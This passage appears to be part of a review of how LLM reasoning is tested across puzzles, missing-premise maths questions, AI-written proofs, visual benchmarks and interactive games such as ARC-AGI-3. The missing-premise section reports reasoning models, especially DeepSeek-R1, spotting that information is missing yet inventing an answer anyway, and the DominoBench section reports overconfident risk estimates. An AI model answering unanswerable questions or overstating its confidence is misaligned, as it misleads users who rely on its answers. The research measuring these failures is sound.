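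The study also corrects an earlier one in which the same two researchers blamed weak search, because models seemed to fail where finding a colouring requires going back on earlier choices. When they compared graphs with the same number of edges, they found that o1-mini and R1 made fewer errors on the graphs that are harder to colour without going back. In the 2026 retest, all six models coloured the graphs at the first three levels, and GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate somewhat beyond that. But Utsho and colleagues scored only the final colourings, so their results don't show whether newer models still invent edges.

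### Questions with a missing premise

Some problems have no answer, and a good reasoner should notice. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a missing-premise problem as one that has exactly one valid answer until one of its premises is removed. In one GSM8K question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. If any of those three numbers is missing, nobody can work out the total.

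The researchers removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K questions and a premise from each of 58 harder problems. They made 300 more questions by pairing questions with the wrong stories, and another 50 by asking for the value of formulas with undefined variables. They tested five ordinary models and seven reasoning models. They counted a model as abstaining if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. GPT-4o graded the responses. The table shows five of the twelve models.

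| Model | Abstained, incomplete GSM8K (%) | Tokens, incomplete GSM8K | Tokens, complete GSM8K | Abstained, undefined formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 202 | 212 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5 | 103 | 156 | 20.0 |
| o1 | 55.7 | 838 | 348 | 78.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 | 6.0 |

R1's responses were more than twice as long when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, and it usually gave an answer anyway. Asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. The reasoning models often detected early that information was missing, but then questioned that conclusion, reread the question and guessed at what the user had meant.

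Fan, Li and colleagues blame the way developers train reasoning models. R1's training fits that explanation, because it rewarded answers that matched a reference, which favors a model that always answers. But o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it abstained more often than any other model in the table on both sets, so such training doesn't have to produce the fault. Ordinary models didn't handle the problem well either, since GPT-4o missed more than half of the gaps in GSM8K. All twelve models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

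### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems concerns whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can happen without any outside force. This proof, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*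 (November 2026), also has a computer-checkable version.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the work needed to compute the determinant grows only as a power of the matrix's size. The proofs show that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with work that grows so slowly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof.

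In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

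### How both sets of results can be true

The results differ partly because they come from different models. The puzzle studies of 2025 tested systems such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while unreleased models from the second half of 2026 produced many of the mathematical results. The retest by Utsho and colleagues supports this explanation, because GPT-5 Pro did far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same puzzles. Bubeck of OpenAI says the collapse ended with GPT-5.5, a later model than any in that retest.

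Errors also have different consequences in these tasks. In Apple's test, one illegal move out of 255 made the whole attempt a failure. A mathematician, or a model writing a proof, can find a wrong step, discard it and try another way. The sign error in October shows that a model capable of new mathematics still makes the kind of slip that would fail a Tower of Hanoi attempt, but in a proof someone can catch the slip and often repair it.

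The software around the model, or harness, catches many of the model's mistakes. If an agent had only one chance in a thousand of finding a proof, the probability that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts would succeed is above 99.99%, and a proof checker would identify the successful one. Real agents' attempts have ideas and mistakes in common, so the true figure would be different, but a checker still makes rare successes usable. The clearest evidence of the harness's role is the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4.1-mini was no better at reasoning than the models that had failed at eight discs, but it solved the puzzle because the harness limited each call to one move, supplied a strategy and used voting.

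Researchers also report the two kinds of result differently. Puzzle studies average over every attempt, while announcements about theorems describe the attempt that worked. Progress on one problem in eleven was enough for hundreds of mathematical papers, but it would look like a collapse on a chart of average accuracy.

The evidence rules out attributing all of the models' successes to memorisation or all of their failures to bad tests. Models can't have memorised a proof of VP ≠ VNP or one for the unit distance problem, and in 2025 they broke rules long before they ran out of tokens and invented edges in small graphs. It is still unknown how much of the later success is due to the models and how much to the harness. To find out, someone would have to give the model behind a 2026 proof a single attempt at a 12-disc tower, without tools, and run Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the system that proved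 the Navier–Stokes result.

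## How is perceptual reasoning tested, and how well do models do?

A logic puzzle in text contains every fact the model needs. When the facts are in a picture or a video, the model has to extract them first, so a wrong answer may come from misreading them or from reasoning badly about them. Several experiments try to separate these two causes, and their results vary by task. In 2024, leading models often failed to detect whether two lines crossed. By 2026, the best models correctly answered about four in five questions about scientific charts, but they were still poor at tracing tangled lines and at predicting what a push would set in motion.

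### How an image becomes tokens

A vision-language model is an LLM that also accepts images. Usually, an image encoder, a separate neural network, cuts the picture into square patches and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each. A connector then converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format the LLM uses for words, and the LLM processes them together with the question. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a picture of 384 by 384 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The encoder usually finishes before the question comes in, so it can't process the part of the picture relevant to the question in more detail.

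A model can lose visual information at each stage. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that 40–60% of an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, changed after the connector. Models also tended to fail on questions about the patches where the connector had lost the most information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that visual information inside the LLM builds up over the early layers and then drops. On three of six tests, all of which involved dividing a picture into regions, the LLM's image tokens were less useful than the original encoder's output.

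However, an LLM can receive visual information and still fail to use it. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) drew pairs of circles that overlapped, touched or stood slightly apart. In the smallest images, the narrowest gap was under three pixels, a fraction of a patch. They trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of two small open models, and it answered questions about circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, whether the vectors came from before or after the connector. The LLM received these details but failed to turn them into correct answers. But an LLM can sometimes compensate for poor visual input. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled part of the processing that relates patches to one another, and the LLM largely made up for it.

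Some newer models have no separate encoder, and the LLM processes the patches directly. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured what such models get from an image by comparing how well they predict the accompanying text under three conditions. If L is the prediction error (loss), then

L_blank − L_real = (L_blank − L_shuffled) + (L_shuffled − L_real).

The left side is everything the image contributes. The first bracket is the information that remains when the patches are shuffled, such as colours and textures, and the second is the information that depends on where things are. If the losses were 2.50 with a blank image, 2.35 with shuffled patches and 2.30 with the real picture, the image would contribute 0.20, of which only 0.05 would come from layout. In their own training runs, information about colours and textures was present after a billion tokens, while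 information about layout started near zero and grew slowly. A model partway through such training may know that a picture shows a cup and a table but not which is on top. Large public models without encoders, such as Gemma 4 12B, do learn layout.

### What the tests ask for

Liu and colleagues list eight visual, eight spatial and six temporal datasets. They divide spatial reasoning into geometric (distances and coordinates), topological (what touches or contains what) and physical (what objects will do), but no dataset in their list tests whether a model can predict a physical outcome. The six temporal datasets use only text questions, not video, and many of the questions are about facts that change over the years, such as who holds an office. Anand and colleagues group visual and temporal reasoning with commonsense and social reasoning, as kinds that depend on context and grounding. They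 count 25 papers on visual or multimodal reasoning, 18 of them from 2025.

The main families of tasks are these:

- **Charts and diagrams.** In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), models count, compare and calculate from scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at counting (89.2% against 76.1% for GPT-5.2) and GPT-5.2 at calculation (82.8% against 79.4%).
- **Spatial relations.** SpatialSense has 5,000 images with captions, and the model must work out which object is above, under or next to which.
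- **Visual puzzles.** RAVEN has 70,000 problems in which a grid of figures follows a hidden rule and the model picks the missing figure.
- **Physical prediction.** Ferrara (2026), in *DominoBench*, shows a still picture of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, with people standing among them. The model must say who dies if the person at the top pushes a ball.
- **Order of events.** *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks with video frames in shuffled or reversed order.

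Most of these tests score only the final answer. Liu and colleagues add that visual question sets usually accept only one answer even when several would be reasonable, and that spatial ones rely on static or simplified scenes.

### Did the model misread the picture or misreason?

The simplest way to check whether a test requires vision is to remove the images. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, without seeing the pictures. Some of those answers must have been guesses, but a test on which models can score that high without the pictures measures knowledge and language as much as vision. The dataset VQA v2.0 reduces this problem by pairing each question with two similar images, so that the wording alone does not give away the answer.

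Ferrara combines this sort of pairing with two other techniques. DominoBench has 427 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ in one measurement, which determines whether a particular person lives. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person labelled C. The seesaw tips and kills C if the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, but stays put if it is 1.50 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

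Four Claude models that answered the whole set were right about the deciding person 57–61% of the time, where chance is 50%. In 50–69% of pairs, they gave the same answer to both pictures, which makes exactly one of the two answers right. If a model does this in 60% of pairs, those pairs contribute 30 percentage points to its score, and it must get 75% of the remaining pairs right to reach 60% overall. On those figures, a model that gives different answers to the two pictures is usually right about both, and its main fault is failing to change its answer when the picture is edited.

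To test whether misreading the images explained the models' errors, Ferrara replaced each image with text giving the exact position of every object. On a subset of 124 items, three Claude models scored 60–64% from the text and 57–59% from the images, so misreading can explain only a small part of their errors. Ferrara then used hints to look for the source of the other errors. A hint pointing to the step that decided the outcome raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 58% to 73%, but Opus 5.5 only from 59% to 65% and Haiku 5.5 from 57% to 59%. When the hint spelled out the necessary calculation, all three reached 82–91%.

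That last hint also supplied quantities that a still picture can't show, such as the ball's speed when it arrives. The models could in principle derive them from the rules in the prompt, which give the strength of gravity and the force of the push, but Ferrara did not measure how well they do so. The models can therefore do the deciding calculation when given its inputs, but the result doesn't show whether, without the hint, they fail to think of the calculation or fail to estimate the speeds.

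*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested models with five questions about each computer-generated image. In order, the questions covered direct observation, relations, measurement, multi-step reasoning and the effect of an imagined change. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of 16 models, scored 82.8% on direct observation but 52.4% on multi-step reasoning. Adding visual grain to the images lowered no model's score by more than 6.1 points. Jawaid and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from combining steps rather than from seeing.

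Neither finding proves this. If a multi-step question depended on three independent readings, each right 82.8% of the time, reading errors alone would lower accuracy to 57%, not far above Gemini's score. And a model that can't judge angles in a clean image will not do much worse in a grainy one. The text version in DominoBench is better evidence because it doesn't require the model to read a picture.

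Jawaid and colleagues do handle guessing well. They correct each score with

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the score from always giving the same answer to a type of question. GPT-5.6 Luna got 38.7% on the questions about imagined changes, which looks like an improvement on its 29.1% for multi-step questions. But constant answers would have scored 41.4% on the former and 27.5% on the latter, so it did worse than no reasoning at all.

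A fourth technique pairs a vision model with a second model that questions it about the picture. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), the second model was an LLM that saw no images. On 100 difficult chart questions from the FigureQA dataset, the vision model alone scored 37.8%, and the pair scored 68.6%. The vision model could evidently extract more from the charts than its direct answers showed. On another dataset, where the vision model alone scored 85.2%, adding the LLM lowered accuracy to 81.0%.

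Extra reasoning time should do little for a model that can't detect the relevant detail, so its effect is another clue to why models fail. The best early reasoning model scored 71.6% on the circle and line tasks in *Vision language models are blind*, no better than an ordinary model. By contrast, on *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), where agents work through long visual tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved no tasks at its lowest effort setting, 21.7% at its second highest and 17.5% at its highest.

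### Failures in two and three dimensions

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* collects errors on flat images and in three-dimensional settings. Shown a person skating on a wooden parquet floor, the model BLIP-2 described the scene as an ice rink. In another case, the text referred to a cylinder lying on its round side, but a model attended mostly to a second cylinder that was standing upright. The survey also includes tests by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58% on seven tasks that the researchers expected people to get entirely right. GPT-4o counted the crossings of two lines correctly 41.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on some tasks when the shapes were further apart.

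The survey describes a test of three-dimensional reasoning in which GPT-4V had to imagine being a cleaning robot one metre wide. From a photograph of a living room, it had to say whether it could pass between the sofa and a table. It replied that it could not physically interact with environments, then guessed that there might not be enough space. Models that plan actions for robots or simulated households left out steps, put them in the wrong order or chose actions that an object does not allow. Small changes in the wording of an instruction could also change the plan.

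The survey offers several explanations. Models may rely on what usually appears in their training data, as BLIP-2 apparently did in associating skates with ice. They may confuse the properties of different objects. Learning to recognise objects also doesn't teach a model how they move. The first explanation fits the skater well, but it can't account for the circles and lines, which have no usual arrangement.

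The models the survey names in these examples all date from 2023 or 2024, so the examples show where the field started.

### How models compare with people in 2026

BabyVision uses 388 questions with little text to test skills that children acquire early, such as following a line, spotting a difference or counting blocks in a stack. Chen and colleagues compared models with adults and with children aged 3 to 12. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 20% below six-year-olds in a pilot study. The table shows its score next to that of adults, along with three video tasks from *Not Another Text Benchmark* and the best unaided result on the full DominoBench.

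| Task | People (%) | Model (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, all tasks | 94.1 | Gemini 3 Pro: 49.7 | not given |
| Video: order of frames | 44 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 30 | 25 |
| Video: what happens next | 80 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 69.6 | 25 |
| Video: moment of contact | 80 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58 | 50 |
| DominoBench, deciding person | not measured | GPT-6.1-Sol: 75 | 50 |

After correcting the video scores for chance with the same formula as before, people score 73% and Gemini 59% on predicting what happens next. On identifying the moment of contact, people score 60% and Gemini 16%, partly because Gemini often reported contact where there was none. People also do poorly at ordering the frames, so that task is a poor measure of any gap between people and machines. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

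Scores on BabyVision have risen quickly. By June 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had reached 68.5%, according to LLM Stats' *BabyVision*. Researchers from Moonshot AI helped build the benchmark, and they also collected 1,400 similar examples for training experiments. Training on similar pictures may therefore explain some of the rise, which would make it weaker evidence that models' vision has improved in general.

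The January results were very uneven. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that the best model counted blocks in three-dimensional stacks correctly 20.5% of the time, while people always counted them correctly. On a task that involved tracing lines through intersections, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. Some of these tasks may be hard to answer in words. People often solve a maze by drawing on it, so Chen and colleagues also had image generators mark the answer on the picture. The generators showed promise at tracking and at spotting fine differences, but they weren't reliable.

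The newest models still have clear weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, the best on *Visual Cipher Bench*, solved 26.7% of its tasks. It solved 80% of the tasks that involve manipulating and simulating objects in space, but no model exceeded 13.3% in any of the other three categories. On DominoBench, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra were right about the deciding person 75% of the time without help, well ahead of the Claude models. The two GPT models got both pictures of a pair entirely right in about 40% of cases. The Claude models were close to chance on pendulums, dominoes and a ball whose notch must face the right way as it passes a person's head. They were also overconfident, and were right only 59–63% of the time when they put the risk of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less.

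Some reported gaps between people and models are overstated because the two did different tasks. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), which tests spatial relations on computer screens, people scored 96.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31–32%. But the people chose between two candidates, so they would have scored 50% by guessing, while the model had to give a point inside the right box.

### Does physical reasoning need a body?

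*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* traces many of these errors to a lack of bodily experience. People learn how objects behave by seeing, touching and moving them, and find out at once when they are wrong. LLMs learn mostly from text, which records only part of this experience. On this view, their errors about the physical world are fundamental, and pictures alone may not fix them. Anand and colleagues also say that LLMs lack grounding in physical experience.

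In one of the survey's examples, a house is inside an electric bulb. When asked whether the bulb is bigger than the house, models answered no, as if the bulb were an ordinary one. The example is weaker support than it seems, because nobody has handled such a bulb. Answering correctly requires noticing the premise and knowing that a container is larger than its contents.

The claim about people is also only partly right. Chen and colleagues cite research in which infants of three to four months expected hidden objects to continue to exist. Infants of that age can't crawl and have handled few objects. Either they learned this largely by watching, which a model could do from video, or they inherited it through evolution. If they inherited it, the explanation would still involve bodies, but those of their ancestors.

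Improvement among models is further evidence that this kind of reasoning does not strictly require a body. GPT-5.6-Sol was right about the deciding person in DominoBench 59% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 75%, though neither has a body. If lacking a body had limited accuracy to around 59%, the newer model should not have improved this much. Lacking a body could still limit accuracy at some higher level.

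The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that touch provides some information that pictures don't. Liu and colleagues describe OCTOPI, a system that combines an LLM with recordings from touch sensors. It estimates how hard or rough an object is, can judge whether an avocado is ripe, and is most useful when visual information is incomplete. The FuSe dataset has more than 27,000 robot trajectories with vision, touch and sound. These systems support the idea that touch matters, but they receive it as recorded data, much as other models receive text. They need information that a body would gather, but this doesn't mean they have to develop in a body.

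The DominoBench results can be read either way. Most of the leading models rose above 80% when given the calculation as a written hint, which suggests that they lacked a piece of arithmetic rather than a feel for falling objects. But the hint included the ball's speed, and experience might teach a sense of how fast things roll. Testing people on the same pictures would help decide between the two readings. If people can't tell by eye whether a counterweight of 1.25 or 1.50 squares will hold, experience with handling objects doesn't supply the missing step either.

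## How is interactive reasoning tested, and how well do models do?

In an interactive test, a model has to try things to learn facts that the task leaves out. DominoBench isn't interactive, because the model sees a still picture and can't push the ball to see what happens. The best-known interactive test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. By September, one model had scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up that used its developer's own memory features.

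### What interaction adds to a question

An interactive task makes the model find information that a fixed question would supply. The model decides what to observe, forms a hypothesis, tests it and changes its plan when the result is unexpected. In some tests it also has to work out what counts as winning. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a cycle, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. The reasoner guesses an explanation (abduction), works out what it predicts (deduction), and uses new observations to strengthen or discard it (induction). Most tests of logical reasoning examine only one of these steps at a time.

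Suppose a box has three switches and a lamp, and a hidden rule determines when the lamp is lit. The model has four candidate rules.

| Switches on | Rule: any on | Rule: all on | Rule: most on | Rule: odd number on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| 1 | lit | dark | dark | lit |
| 2 | lit | dark | lit | dark |
| 3 | lit | lit | lit | lit |

Trying no switches or all three eliminates no rules, because all four give the same result. Trying one switch eliminates two rules, and trying two switches then shows which of the remaining two is correct. Guaranteeing an answer takes at least two tests, because a test with two possible results can at best halve the number of candidates. In general, guaranteeing an answer among N candidates takes at least log₂ N such tests.

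The choice of candidate rules matters as much as the choice of tests. Three switches have 2³ = 8 settings, and the lamp could be lit or dark in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A model that ruled nothing out in advance would have to try all eight settings. With eight switches there are 256 settings, and ten tests would cover only about 4% of them. The model therefore has to guess that the rule is simple and choose tests that could prove the guess wrong.

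### The Oracle benchmark

Yin and colleagues' benchmark, Oracle, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, consists of 96 "black boxes" like the lamp. Each contains a hidden function that turns an input into an output. The model chooses inputs for a fixed number of turns, usually ten, and then predicts the outputs for inputs it has not tried. There are six types of task:

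- **Code.** The model sets the input of a hidden algorithm and looks up variables at selected points while it runs.
- **Circuits.** The model sets a row of switches and sees the output of every gate.
- **Physics.** The model names a moment in time and receives the positions of all the objects in a mechanical system.
- **Encryption.** The model submits a message and receives the encrypted version.
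- **Puzzles.** The model asks questions to find a hidden answer.
- **Game strategy.** The model plays against a program, works out how it plays and tries to beat it.

Of the 32 models tested, 19 passed a short entry test. OpenAI's o3 came first on five of the six types when allowed ten turns and on four when allowed twenty. It scored above 70% on most of the easy boxes but about 40% on most of the hard ones.

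Yin and colleagues argue that the models' main weakness was planning what to try. When they gave models twice as many turns and a second attempt at each test question, average accuracy rose by more than 10% on code, circuits and puzzles but hardly at all on physics, encryption and game strategy. They attribute the physics result mainly to poor calculation. Because they changed both at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement on code, circuits and puzzles came from the extra turns.

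A second experiment tests planning more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini explored circuits and ciphers, seeing either each output immediately or all the outputs only after choosing their last input. Accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions, although immediate feedback should help a model that adapts its plan.

Equal scores alone would not prove that the models failed to adapt. In the lamp example, the best two tests are the same whatever the first one shows, so immediate feedback would not help there either. The records of what the models tried are better evidence. On an easy eight-switch circuit, o4-mini turned on the switches one at a time, in order, and tried only one pair together. On a zigzag cipher, which rearranges the letters of a message, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted short words and single letters, though a single letter can't show how the cipher rearranges them.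 Both models then got every test question wrong.

Yin and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and found none that consistently adapted its exploration to its latest observations. They say people can do this, though they base that partly on Peirce's theory and partly on a rudimentary test of people.

### Finding evidence and revising beliefs

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 474 small games, each at five levels of difficulty. A program hides a set, sequence, tree or graph, and the model asks questions until it is ready to submit an answer. In the simplest example, the program picks a number from 1 to 4. The model may ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. Asking the first two questions always identifies the number, while guessing one number at a time takes 2.25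 questions on average.

The researchers also tested how models handle changing evidence. In each game, the program answered the model's second question wrongly and corrected the answer on the next turn. For example, if the number is 4, the program might say correctly that it is even and then wrongly that it is not greater than 2, which leads the model to conclude that the number is 2. After the correction, the model should keep "even", discard "not greater than 2" and switch to 4. In a milder test, the researchers added irrelevant text to the rules and answers.

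| Model | Games solved (%) | Average turns when successful | Solved with irrelevant text (%) | Solved with a corrected answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 6.8 | 70.3 | 57.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6 | 12.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 7.9 | 42.8 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 10.1 | 40.3 | 36.0 |

A single corrected answer lowered every model's score more than irrelevant text did. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost nearly 17 percentage points, even though no false information remained after the correction. Models' scores rose slightly, however, when a new game began with the full record of a previous one still in view.

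In a further test, the models received the answers to every permitted question at once. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate to 54.8% but lowered Gemini's to 70.8%, so choosing questions was not Gemini's main difficulty. The models then identified observations as unnecessary, and the researchers removed them. Gemini discarded 83% of the evidence, and its success rate fell to 48.9%. The models often discarded facts they needed, although discarding that much can be reasonable, since the single fact that the number equals 4 makes all the others redundant.

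The absolute scores are less informative than the drops. The researchers removed games that their trial models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, which pushes scores towards the middle. They also counted incorrectly formatted moves as failures, and Gemini made 316 of these errors. If that count covers all 2,370 combinations of game and difficulty, formatting errors caused about half of Gemini's failures. The average number of turns covers only successful games, so it favours a model that solves only the easier ones.

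### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI series began with fixed puzzles in 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest benchmark.

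LLMs without a long chain of thought did poorly on these puzzles, even as they grew much larger. In December 2024 Chollet announced that a preview version of o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation regards o1 and o3 as the first LLM-based systems to show some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model it had verified by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system built on Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per task by repeatedly refining its solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls this kind of system a "refinement loop" because it uses feedback to improve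 a program for one task step by step. Such a system resembles an interactive reasoner, except that all the evidence is available from the start.

A year later, four competition teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24%.

The organisers had begun to doubt what such scores measured. Developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, so that few hidden puzzles remain unfamiliar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC-AGI.

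### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games, 110 of them hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys, click on a cell, or both. The games have no instructions or stated goal, and the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

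ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), an account of an early trial, explains why the benchmark counts actions. Every player uses some actions to explore and the rest to carry out a plan. A program that acts at random may eventually finish a level, but it will need far more actions. In the trial, the winning program took 255,964 actions and scored 12.58%, and random search beat some of the games too easily. For the full benchmark, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

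If people need h actions for a level and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The ratio of human actions to agent actions is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. The formula squares this cap, giving a maximum score of about 132%, although the paper's text says 115%. Each level's weight equals its number, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

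Suppose an agent completes the first three of five levels with as many actions as people, takes twice as many on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 46.7%,

although it completed 80% of the levels.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper describes the effect as negligible, since an agent could score at most 4% on a level after that many actions. But players must complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on level 1 would also lose the later levels, which make up most of the score, even if it would have learned those quickly.

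The human baseline comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI, but the human score means that some of the people who tried each game finished it, while the AI score measures how efficiently models played. A typical person who got stuck on a game's last level would score well below 100% on the scale used for models.

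### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also examined 160 recorded games and found three common faults.

Models often identified what an action did without working out its purpose. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a symbol-matching game as if it were Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks.

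The third fault was drawing a false conclusion from success. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept applying that theory. Completing one level was therefore poor evidence that the model had understood the game. Coding agents did much of the analysis, and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode rather than from its official run.

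Four months later, on 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models have since gone further.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | not given |
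| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The December figures come from Faisal. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

GPT-6 Astra also played more efficiently than the human baseline in a run with the provider's harness, using fewer actions on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. They found instead that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people.

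Astra's notes help explain how it played. It recorded objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. One line, for example, gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. GPT-5.5, by contrast, came up with many ideas about a game without settling on one.

### The model or the harness?

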